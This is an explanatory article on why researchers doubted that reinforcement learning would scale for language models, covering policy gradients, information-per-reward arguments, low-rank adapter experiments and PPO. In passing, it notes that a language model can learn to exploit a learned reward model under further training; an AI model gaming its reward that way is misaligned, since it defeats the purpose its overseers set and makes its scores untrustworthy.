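# Why researchers doubted that reinforcement learning would scale on language models

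## How does reinforcement learning train a language model, and what was doubted?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, the model samples one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network makes an attempt, a person or program scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The best-known early successes of reinforcement learning were in Atari games, chess and Go.

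Until the end of 2023, many researchers expected reinforcement learning to remain a small final step in training language models. They thought a model acquired nearly all its ability from training on text, and that rewards only refined the result. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1 and credited the model's large gains in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning. Other developers soon followed. The earlier doubts had technical grounds, and understanding them requires knowing roughly how the training works.

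### One problem in three stages

Developers usually train a language model in three stages, and a single arithmetic problem can show what happens in each. One such problem, from *Lecture 5* of Nathan Lambert's course on the subject, is to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, nowadays trillions of tokens. Suppose this text includes a web page that lists the primes from 2 to 19 and gives their sum, 77. At each position on the page, the training method compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable. Each comma in the list counts as much as the token "77". Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that pretraining reinforces every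 token equally, whatever its quality or later usefulness.

A model fresh from pretraining may be able to add up the primes in a quiz question and still fail to answer it. It may write a second question instead, because on a worksheet one question often follows another. In a real example from Lambert's RLHF Book, the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B received the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gave the right name, then continued with unrelated dates and scraps of web metadata.

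Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write or select good answers to many questions, and the model learns to imitate these answers with the same next-token method. For the primes problem, the example answer might list the eight primes and end with their sum.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer instead of being given the text of one. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the reward, is called an episode. A program checks the end of the attempt, and the reward is 1 if it finds 77 and 0 otherwise. An attempt that leaves out the 2 and arrives at 75 gets the same reward of 0 as one that counts 1 as a prime and arrives at 78.

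The order of these stages is a convention. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), for example, describes reinforcement learning on copies of a model saved early in pretraining, with no supervised stage in between.

### The policy-gradient update

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses a policy gradient, a method that raises the probability of sampled outputs in proportion to their reward. "Policy" is the field's word for the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. For a prompt $x$ and a sampled answer $y$, the update follows

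$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters and $J$ its average reward. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, and its logarithm is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Moving the parameters along the gradient of that logarithm makes the answer more likely. The reward $r$ is the answer's score, and the baseline $b$ estimates the model's usual score on this prompt. The update makes the answer more likely if $r$ is above $b$ and less likely if $r$ is below $b$, and a larger difference produces a larger update. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and over answers sampled from the model, which in practice is estimated from a batch of samples.

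Suppose the model currently reaches 77 in one of four attempts, so the baseline is 0.25. A correct attempt then has a weight of 0.75, and the update makes every token in it more likely. A wrong attempt has a weight of −0.25, and the update makes every token in it less likely, even the good ones. For example, the attempt that left out the 2 may have listed the other seven primes correctly. The useful tokens show a net gain only over many attempts.

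Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, provided that the baseline does not depend on the answer sampled. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so the baseline's average contribution is

$$b(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The baseline reduces noise. If the check gave a reward of 101 for a right answer and 100 for a wrong one, an update without a baseline would push strongly towards every attempt, right or wrong, and the one-point difference would emerge only after a very large number of samples. Subtracting a baseline near 100 leaves little besides that difference. Methods estimate the baseline differently. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the standard method for language models until about 2024, trains a second network to do it, while GRPO (group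 relative policy optimisation) compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

Wang and colleagues show that the same formula also covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning if the difference between reward and baseline is set to 1 and the text comes from a fixed collection instead of from the model. Much of the later argument depends on these two differences. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a good answer itself before it can learn from it, and a single number is then the feedback for the entire text.

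### Rewards and the KL penalty

A program can mark answers to the primes problem. Rewards that come from an automatic check, such as matching the final answer or running software tests, are called verifiable rewards. Most requests to a chatbot have no such check, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on a reward model, a network that learns from human choices to predict which of several answers people would prefer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, fitted a reward model to their choices, and then trained a language model to score highly on it.

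A reward model is only dependable on text that resembles the text it learned from. If the language model moves too far away, it can reach high scores with writing that no person would like. Ziegler and colleagues guarded against this by changing the reward to

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

where $\rho$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from it. An answer that is as probable as it was before training costs nothing. An answer that has become a hundred times more probable costs about 4.6 times $\beta$. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the deduction is known as the KL penalty. In common implementations, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score arrives once, at the end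 of the answer, while the penalty applies token by token.

### From translation to reasoning models

Researchers applied policy gradients to neural text generation well before chatbots. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues used them for translation, summarisation and image captions. In translation the reward was BLEU, which measures the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one. The method never converged in a reasonable time when they started from a random model. With a vocabulary of around 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a random string has almost no chance of earning a reward. They therefore trained the model on human translations first, then introduced reinforcement learning gradually, beginning with the last two or three words of each sentence. The score on German-to-English translation rose from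 17.74 to 20.73. A rival method that used no reward reached 20.12, so only a slim margin can be credited to reinforcement learning. The margin was wider in summarisation, where the rival did worse than ordinary training.

RLHF on pretrained language models dates from 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human comparisons to train a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages in a chosen style. People preferred its text to the untuned model's 86% of the time. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT combined supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and PPO, which became the usual recipe, and ChatGPT then made RLHF widely known. Most people had this kind of reinforcement learning in mind at the end of 2023, when the doubts were most settled.

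OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) compared it with the company's earlier model GPT-4o on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. With one attempt at each problem, GPT-4o solved 12% on average and o1 solved 74%. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and published its training method. R1 reached comparable results with GRPO and verifiable rewards.

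### Three different doubts

Scepticism about reinforcement learning involved at least three claims. People often conflated them, but a result can refute one without refuting the others.

One claim was that reinforcement learning would not work on text at all. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, asked whether it was practical for language and found "relatively little consensus" that it was worth using rather than collecting more supervised examples. Training was unstable, and they suspected that the number of choices at each step was the cause. GPT-2 and GPT-3 choose among some 50,000 tokens, far more than most reinforcement learning algorithms were built to handle. In their own experiments, however, reinforcement learning with a learned reward did better than supervised training on five times as much data.

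Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar change of mind. Many of its researchers had at first preferred supervised examples for their "denser signal", and reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability. They later called it highly effective, particularly for its cost. By the end of 2023, the claim was therefore hard to defend for a pretrained model. The failure that Ranzato and colleagues reported is still a fair warning for a model that starts from random parameters.

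A more moderate claim, with better evidence, was that reinforcement learning works but only adjusts style. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice sections of a range of exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. In the same year, the paper *LIMA* proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and afterwards learns mainly which format to use. The *RLHF Book* describes this as a belief that the whole field had to overcome.

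The GPT-4 comparison is sound evidence about the training OpenAI had done. However, RLHF rewards the model for responses people prefer to read, not for correct exam answers, and the usual KL penalty discourages large departures from the starting model. One would expect a small effect on exam scores under those conditions, so the comparison doesn't show what a reward for correctness would do. The Llama 2 team already suspected that even training on human preferences could achieve more, since people can judge answers they could not have written.

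The third claim was that reinforcement learning might work, and might even teach a model something, but would never improve it enough to justify a large amount of computation. This claim is consistent with every success of RLHF. The model must write out a whole attempt for each reward, and a reward model becomes less reliable the harder one trains against it, so it was reasonable to expect the gains from further training to shrink early. There was little public evidence, partly because the early runs were small. The style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, for example, used two million episodes of 24 tokens each, or about 48 million generated tokens.

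OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's final prediction error in pretraining from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its computation. A company deciding where to spend its next hundred million dollars had no comparably reliable curve for reinforcement learning on language models. For this reason, a plot in the o1 announcement was as important as the exam score. It showed accuracy rising steadily as OpenAI used more computation for reinforcement learning, though the computation axis was logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computation. The following sections check all three claims against the evidence, beginning with the technical arguments behind them.

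### Researchers who expected more from reward

Not all researchers shared these doubts. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities, including language, serve the maximisation of reward. They conjectured that a powerful enough agent in a rich enough environment would acquire these abilities by trial and error. Their main example was DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward that was zero until the final move, then plus one for a win or minus one for a loss. It learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

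They acknowledged how much language research had achieved by predicting text, but doubted that prediction alone would be enough. People use language to get things done, and a rich environment keeps producing situations that no collection of text covers. They thought that learning from a fixed body of data may be enough only for problems whose solutions are already largely in the data.

Some of the replies objected on principle. *Reward is not enough* (2022) called reward maximisation an incomplete framework for intelligence, and *Scalar reward is not enough* objected to expressing reward as a single number. Silver and colleagues conceded a good deal to the engineering doubts, and offered no guarantee about how many attempts learning would take. On whether a reward carries enough information to learn from, they answered that an agent can also learn from richer signals, such as predictions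 of what it will observe next. Pretraining gives a language model a similar signal in very large quantities, but it does not make the reward itself any richer. Doubters could still ask how much a model learns from a single number at the end of a long text.

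## How much can a model learn from one reward?

The most famous argument against relying on reinforcement learning is about how little information it provides. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, presented it in 2016 at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He said that if intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) describes the image as one of the most popular memes in AI.

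### The cake and its numbers

In *A Path to AI*, a set of slides from about the same time, LeCun gave each part of the cake a number of bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pure reinforcement learning, the machine predicts a single reward that arrives "once in a while", which he put at a few bits for some samples. In supervised learning, it predicts a category or a few numbers for each input, which he put at 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. In unsupervised learning, which he also called predictive learning, it predicts any part of its input from any other part. His example was predicting future frames of video, at millions of bits per sample.

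He used these figures to argue that the more information a machine has to predict in each sample, the larger it can be for a given number of samples. In support he quoted a 2014 Reddit comment by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and a person lives for about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so experience would have to supply some 10<sup>5</sup> constraints per second to set every synapse. Hinton thought that only the senses could deliver that much, and an occasional reward supplies many orders of magnitude less.

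LeCun added that this was "not a jab at RL", since his laboratory worked on reinforcement learning and had won a 2016 competition for agents that play the video game Doom. But further down the same slide, he wrote that model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards without learning to predict its surroundings, works in games but not really in the real world. He also conceded that the millions of bits in predictive learning are "unreliable".

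In February 2019 LeCun revised his cake analogy, replacing "unsupervised" learning with "self-supervised" learning, in which the data provides its own labels. Next-token prediction is self-supervised because the label is the next token in the text, and Synced lists OpenAI's early GPT model as an example of self-supervised learning. The revised analogy therefore matches how developers later trained chatbots. Lambert describes training on internet text as the cake, supervised fine-tuning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry.

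Reinforcement learning researchers replied with their own drawings of the cake. A group at DeepMind covered one in cherries to show that an agent can receive many rewards. Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, showed that picture at NIPS in 2017 together with a method called hindsight experience replay. The method treats whatever an agent achieved as if it had been the goal, so even a failed attempt yields a useful reward. Both replies concern the number of rewards, not the small amount of information in each one.

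### Counting the bits in a pass or a fail

LeCun's millions came from video, so the comparison needs new numbers for text. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. On average, the mark carries at most

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This quantity, the entropy, measures how uncertain the result was beforehand. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $p=0.5$. A model that adds up the primes below 20 correctly in one of four attempts gets 0.81 bits per attempt. At $p=0.01$ the figure is about 0.08. A success on such a hard problem would be worth 6.6 bits, but it comes only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure is worth about 0.014 bits because everyone expected it. The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the model solves 99% of the time also yields about 0.08 bits.

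In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. A reasonable assumption is that a model that can already guess much of what comes next gets 3 bits per token, or 30,000 bits from a text of 10,000 tokens. If the model instead writes 10,000 tokens itself and receives one pass-or-fail reward at the end, it gets at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token.

| Success rate | Most bits in one pass/fail reward | Bits in 10,000 tokens of pretraining, as a multiple |
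|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 64,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 370,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 2.6 million |

In an essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that the information a model gains per unit of computation is the number of samples per unit of computation times the number of bits per sample. Critics had mostly discussed the samples, since a model has to write out a long attempt to obtain a single one. Patel pointed out that the bits per sample are also scarce for most of training. For example, pretraining shows a model that the next word after "The sky is" is "blue". An untrained model that learns from reward might guess "halcyon" and receive only the signal that it was wrong, with some 100,000 other tokens left to try.

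The success rates at which a reward is informative are also hard to reach. Patel argued that, under the usual scaling laws, going from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in 10,000 takes about as much computation as going from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. To reach an informative success rate, an untrained model would use nearly all of the computation at rates where a reward provides almost no information.

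The blogger bledden, in *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, tested the count with 60 small training runs in which a model had to memorise a random number between 1 and N. A model that was given the number needed about the same few episodes however large N was, while a model told only "right" or "wrong" needed a number of episodes that grew in proportion to N. The count therefore describes learning speed well when, as in this task, nothing the model already knows can help it.

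### A loss of a thousand to a million times

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to current systems. He estimated that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per unit of computation by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Writing a year after o1's release, he accepted that reinforcement learning had produced dramatic improvements.

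Ord estimated how much a model can learn from each token in pretraining. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. That falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 once it can also use the preceding text. Ord took 3 bits as typical of most of training.

For reinforcement learning, Ord needed the length of an attempt, which the large American developers rarely publish. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 after an update in May 2025, so Ord took 10,000 tokens as a conservative length for reasoning problems. The upper end of his range comes from agents that work on long software tasks. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, counting both what it read and what it wrote. With that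 allowance, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that it wrote about a million tokens on each. Three bits per token is 3 million times as much as one bit per million tokens, so Ord's "million" is an order-of-magnitude figure.

The assumption of 3 bits is the least certain part of this estimate. Ord checked it against GPT-4, which he took to have about 10<sup>12</sup> parameters and 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of training text. If each parameter holds about 30 bits, the model has room for 3 bits per token. But experiments on synthetic data have found that networks can store only about 2 bits per parameter, which would leave room for 0.2 bits per token. Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with a former OpenAI researcher, did a similar calculation for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and its 15 trillion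 training tokens, and arrived at 0.07 bits per token. Even at that figure, pretraining provides 700 times as much information per token as one perfectly informative reward after 10,000 tokens.

Ord cautioned that such numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn less from either method. Partial credit can raise the limit for reinforcement learning. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. He also noted that much internet text has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

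### Storing the lesson in a small adapter

If reinforcement learning delivers so few bits, a very small set of adjustable numbers should be enough to store everything it teaches. John Schulman, who had earlier led the work on PPO at OpenAI, tested this prediction with Thinking Machines Lab in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025).

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a way to train a large model cheaply. It freezes each of the model's weight matrices $W$ and adds a correction built from two thin matrices,

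$$W'=W+\gamma BA,$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant and training changes only $A$ and $B$. The rank is the width of the thin matrices, and it determines how much the adapter can store. At rank 1, the adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has about 3 million parameters.

Schulman also gave a short proof of the one-bit limit. The policy-gradient update from one attempt is a product, $G=S\cdot A_{\text{dv}}$. The factor $S$ is the gradient of the attempt's log-probability, and $A_{\text{dv}}$, the advantage, is the reward minus the baseline. $S$ may contain billions of numbers, but it depends only on the model and the text that the model wrote. It would be the same whatever the task rewarded. All the news about the reward function $R$ therefore has to come through the advantage, and

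$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\le H(A_{\text{dv}}).$$

The left side is the information the update carries about the reward function, given the training so far. If the reward is only pass or fail, this is at most about one bit, no matter how large the model is.

One of the experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards could supply at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had almost ten times that many parameters and, as this implied, matched the accuracy of training all 8 billion parameters. A larger experiment with harder problems and a different model gave the same result. But in supervised training on large datasets, low-rank adapters eventually fell behind full training, apparently because they ran out of capacity.

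Schulman also applied the count to R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by running reinforcement learning on a pretrained model with no supervised stage in between. The run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million episodes. Its rewards therefore held at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, fewer than two million tokens of ordinary text, or perhaps fifteen novels, would hold as much information. Llama 3 was trained on several million times as much text.

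A 3-million-parameter adapter can store far more than 320,000 bits, so its success is consistent with that count but doesn't show how few bits the model needed. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much smaller adapter. Its few trained numbers control fixed random combinations of directions already present in the model's weights, and many layers share the same numbers. With 13 trained parameters, 26 bytes in all, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family rose from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. With 120 parameters, it reached 95%.

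The training went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, which produced 90,000 rewards. Those rewards could have carried at most 90,000 bits of information, but the trained parameters take up only 208 bits. The fifteen-point gain therefore needed only a small fraction of the information the rewards could have carried.

Some of that gain may reflect the form of the answers. With a different prompt format and harder training problems, the same model had a published starting score of 88% on GSM8K and ended at 92%. The gain on harder tests is more convincing. The average across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40% to 50% when training changed only 13 parameters, and to 55% when it changed the whole model. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same result. They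 mention evidence that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, a few bits were enough partly because the model had less left to learn.

### Why a few bits can change so much

A bit count measures how many alternatives a signal can tell apart, not how much the chosen one differs from the others. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick one option out of a million, and if the options are ways of working through a problem, the choice affects every answer the model gives afterward. Selecting a habit of checking each step before giving the result takes very little information, provided the model can already check a step. Learning what a prime number is takes far more, but the model has already done that in pretraining.

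Hinton's calculation concerns a brain that has to set all its synapses from experience, much like a network with random parameters. It does not apply to reinforcement learning on a language model, which only has to adjust parameters that next-token prediction has already set.

Some bits are also more useful than others, yet next-token training gives every token the same weight. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* makes this point about supervised examples. A worked solution mixes useful steps with one person's phrasing and layout, and the model has to absorb all of it because nothing marks the useful parts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem several times. Features that help tend to appear in the attempts that pass, while incidental features appear equally in passing and failing attempts and cancel out over many samples.

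The supervised runs of Morris and colleagues fit this explanation. With 13 parameters, supervised training reached 83% on GSM8K, while reinforcement learning reached 91%. Supervised training needed adapters 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because the supervised model was trained on solutions it had not written. The gap may therefore come partly from the unfamiliar text and not only from the absence of a reward.

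The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), whose author at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, offers a comparison without that flaw. It compares policy gradients with fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, using next-token prediction. The fine-tuning gives feedback on every token, so judged by bits per token it should be far superior to a policy gradient, but according to the essay it does worse in practice.

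That result is less surprising than it looks, because the simple count is wrong for text that the model wrote itself. Such text adds no information about the world, so the only new information is which attempts passed. The policy gradient receives that too, and it can also learn from the failures, which the filtering discards. A similar correction applies to a puzzle about RLHF in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A reward model can only lose information from the human choices it learned from, and sampling from the language model creates none, yet this indirect procedure gives the best results. Since the amount of information can't have grown, any explanation has to lie in how well training uses it.

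The 2026 essay explains the advantage of reinforcement learning in terms of signal and noise. Next-token training pushes a model in many directions at once, and the push towards solving one kind of task is lost among the others. A reward contributes far less information, but all of it concerns the task. The author calls the theory speculative, and it rests on general experience of training rather than on a new experiment. The observation behind it is easier to check, since reinforcement learning often produces large gains on a task within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes within ten.

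The essay also accepts that the shortage of bits is severe when reinforcement learning has to supply everything, as it did for agents that learned Atari games from nothing. Those agents needed enormous amounts of play to learn games that a person picks up in minutes. Extra parameters did little for them, which the essay attributes to how little information the training provided. LeCun's claim about the size of the machine was sound for that kind of training. Andrej Karpathy told Patel about an early OpenAI project in which agents were trained to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The rewards were too rare for them to learn anything, and he now thinks that such agents needed to be built on a language model.

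The mistake was to infer that the improvement would be small because the number of bits was small. That would follow if every bit added the same amount of ability, but nobody had shown that it did. LeCun instead argued in his slides that reward alone can't train a large network, which still fits the evidence well.

Ord suggested that reinforcement learning teaches a few tasks in depth, while pretraining improves thousands of skills that nobody had in mind. He expected that as developers relied more on rewards, fewer surprising abilities would appear outside the tasks they trained on. Dylan Patel and AJ (2025) give some evidence against a strict version of this view in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*. They report that o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. It combined skills such as zooming in on an image and reasoning about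 the details. One example can't show how far such transfer goes, and a model's knowledge of places comes from pretraining.

### A much larger cherry

By the end of 2024, LeCun's cake analogy had become a way to describe reinforcement learning's success. *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses*, a December post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, states that the cherry on the cake "has finally been realized".

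Dan Roberts, a researcher at OpenAI, went further at AI Ascent, an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, which published his talk on 8 May 2025 as *9 Years to AGI?*. According to a Chinese transcript, Roger's Note's *九年內實現AGI?* (2025), Roberts compared the computation used to train a series of models. GPT-4o's was all pretraining, o1 added some reinforcement learning, and o3 perhaps a little more. In the future models he imagined, reinforcement learning took up most of the total. He then showed LeCun's slide and said that OpenAI wanted to turn the meme upside down, with a cake of the same size crushed under a giant cherry.

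Roberts described the charts as schematic, and they showed what developers hoped to do more than what they had done. Dylan Patel and AJ reprinted one a month later with the caption "Where the labs want to go". They added that developers were still spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining.

Roberts also sized the parts of the cake by computation, whereas LeCun sized them by information. A developer could spend most of its computation on reinforcement learning and still get nearly all of the model's information from text. Lambert makes a similar distinction in his 2026 lecture, where he says that with agents, reinforcement learning may take more than a cherry's share of the compute, though training still follows the order of the cake.

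Learning from reward yields few bits per unit of computation, but companies will keep using it as long as the bits are valuable enough. Longer tasks require more computation for each bit. Ord quotes the software developer Steve Newman's example of a model that has to learn to manage month-long projects. With one verdict per project, the model would receive one bit of learning per month.

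## Was deep reinforcement learning too wasteful and unstable?

If each reward carries little information, learning should be slow, and people who trained agents for games and simulated robots had often found that it was. They had also found that the same program with the same settings could learn a task on one run and fail on the next, which the small amount of information per reward does not predict. This record gave deep reinforcement learning, meaning reinforcement learning with neural networks, a poor reputation that carried over to its use on language models.

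### The record from games and robots

Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google, set out the complaints in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). One of his examples was Rainbow DQN, a DeepMind agent that learned 57 Atari games, each from scratch. Its median score reached the human level after about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play. The previous best agent had needed 70 million frames, and the original 2015 DQN had not reached that level after 200 million.

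Simulated running also took a lot of computation. To train simulated bodies to run over obstacles, DeepMind used 64 workers for more than 100 hours, which Irpan counted as 6,400 CPU hours. Another group had produced comparable movement in 2012 with no training, by planning each step inside the physics simulator. As a rule of thumb, Irpan wrote, a method built for a particular problem nearly always beats reinforcement learning on it.

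Irpan found the instability worse than the waste. In one standard exercise, an agent has to balance a pendulum. It receives three numbers, outputs one, and earns more reward the closer the pendulum gets to upright. After Irpan fixed every bug he could find, three of ten runs still failed, though the runs differed only in the random seed, which determines a run's random choices. "A 30% failure rate counts as working," he wrote. When a run failed, he could not tell whether the cause was a bug, a poor setting or bad luck.

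Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, measured how much chance affected training results. They trained a simulated two-legged runner ten times with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Many researchers published averages of five runs or fewer, so they could easily have mistaken a difference caused by chance for progress.

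Small design choices had effects just as large. On a simulated hopping robot, PPO scored 2,790 when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, but 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. In some tests, multiplying all rewards by a constant determined whether an agent learned at all.

Irpan suspected that the sensitivity came from the way the agent gets its data. A reinforcement learning agent produces its training examples through its own behaviour, whereas in supervised learning a bad start does not change the examples. An agent that happens to find a few rewards early therefore gets better data and improves quickly, while one that finds none becomes increasingly confident that nothing works.

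### Irpan's conditions, applied to mathematics problems

Irpan still had some hope for the field. From its successes, he identified five properties that make a problem easier for reinforcement learning. He considered none of them essential, but thought that more were better. He didn't discuss language models that answer mathematics problems, but the properties can be checked against that case.

He wanted experience to be easy to generate in nearly unlimited amounts. A language model can attempt the same problem as often as a developer likes, without the repairs a robot would need. The amount of computation is manageable too. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Each update used 1,024 attempts and took five to six GPU hours, or about 20 seconds of one GPU's time per attempt.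 Problems with known answers are harder to get than attempts, but the team needed only 4,096 of these problems.

He also recommended simplifying the problem. OpenAI's first agent for the video game Dota 2 played only the early part of one-on-one matches, with a single character. Restricting training to questions with a single checkable answer is a similar simplification, but it leaves out proofs, essays and most of what people ask a chatbot.

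Reinforcement learning on language models lacks self-play, in which an agent improves by competing against itself. A mathematics problem does not get harder as the model improves, so developers have to supply harder ones.

The reward should be clean, learnable and hard to game. Checking the final answer comes close to meeting these criteria, and certainly closer than the automatic measure in Irpan's example, where a summariser scored well but wrote broken summaries. The reward is learnable only if the model sometimes reaches a right answer.

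Irpan's remaining condition is that shaped rewards, which give partial credit along the way, should arrive quickly and often. The answer check gives no partial credit, so the condition does not strictly apply, but a single reward after thousands of tokens is the opposite of the fast feedback he wanted.

Mathematics problems thus meet Irpan's conditions on experience, simplicity and clean rewards, but fall short on self-play and fast feedback. RLHF meets the conditions less well because its reward comes from a learned model, which the language model can learn to exploit with further training. By Irpan's criteria, a sceptic in 2023 had good reason to doubt that RLHF would produce large gains, but much less reason to doubt that training on checkable answers would.

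Irpan's figures also come from agents that began with random parameters. The futures he thought plausible included using reinforcement learning "just as the fine-tuning step" after supervised learning, as the first AlphaGo had done, and giving agents good prior knowledge. He expected such knowledge of the real world to be very hard to build in, but pretraining supplied it for tasks that consist of text. The 83 hours of Atari play are therefore a poor guide to how many attempts a pretrained model needs. In the 13-parameter experiment by Morris and colleagues, 90,000 attempts were enough for a large gain.

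### PPO on a language model

There were still reasons to expect more instability on text. A controller for the simulated runner sets the forces on a few joints. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, hundreds of times in a row, and then receives one reward. PPO, the standard method, also required a good deal of machinery:

1. The policy, which is the language model in training, writes answers to a batch of prompts. The software stores the probability of each token it chose.
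2. The reward model scores each finished answer. A frozen copy of the starting model, known as the reference model, provides the probabilities for the KL penalty.
3. The value network reads each partial answer and predicts the reward still to come. A comparison of these predictions with the actual reward gives every token an advantage, which is positive if the attempt went better than expected from that point.
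4. The software splits the batch into smaller portions and updates the policy on each in turn.
5. It also adjusts the value network to predict the actual rewards better. Then it discards the batch, and the updated policy writes new answers.

By the second portion in step 4, the policy has already changed, so the answers come from a slightly older version of it. Researchers call such data off-policy. PPO compensates with the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and limits how far that ratio can drive the update. For a token $y_t$ with advantage $A_t$, it maximises

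$$\min\big(w_tA_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token, and the function "clip" keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the token had a probability of 0.10 when the answer was generated. The token stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 0.12 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if the advantage is negative. This limits how much one batch can change the policy.

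The procedure needs four networks: the policy, the value network, the reference model and the reward model. If each has 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, their weights occupy 560 gigabytes. The policy and the value network need several times more memory than their weights, because training also stores their gradients and running averages.

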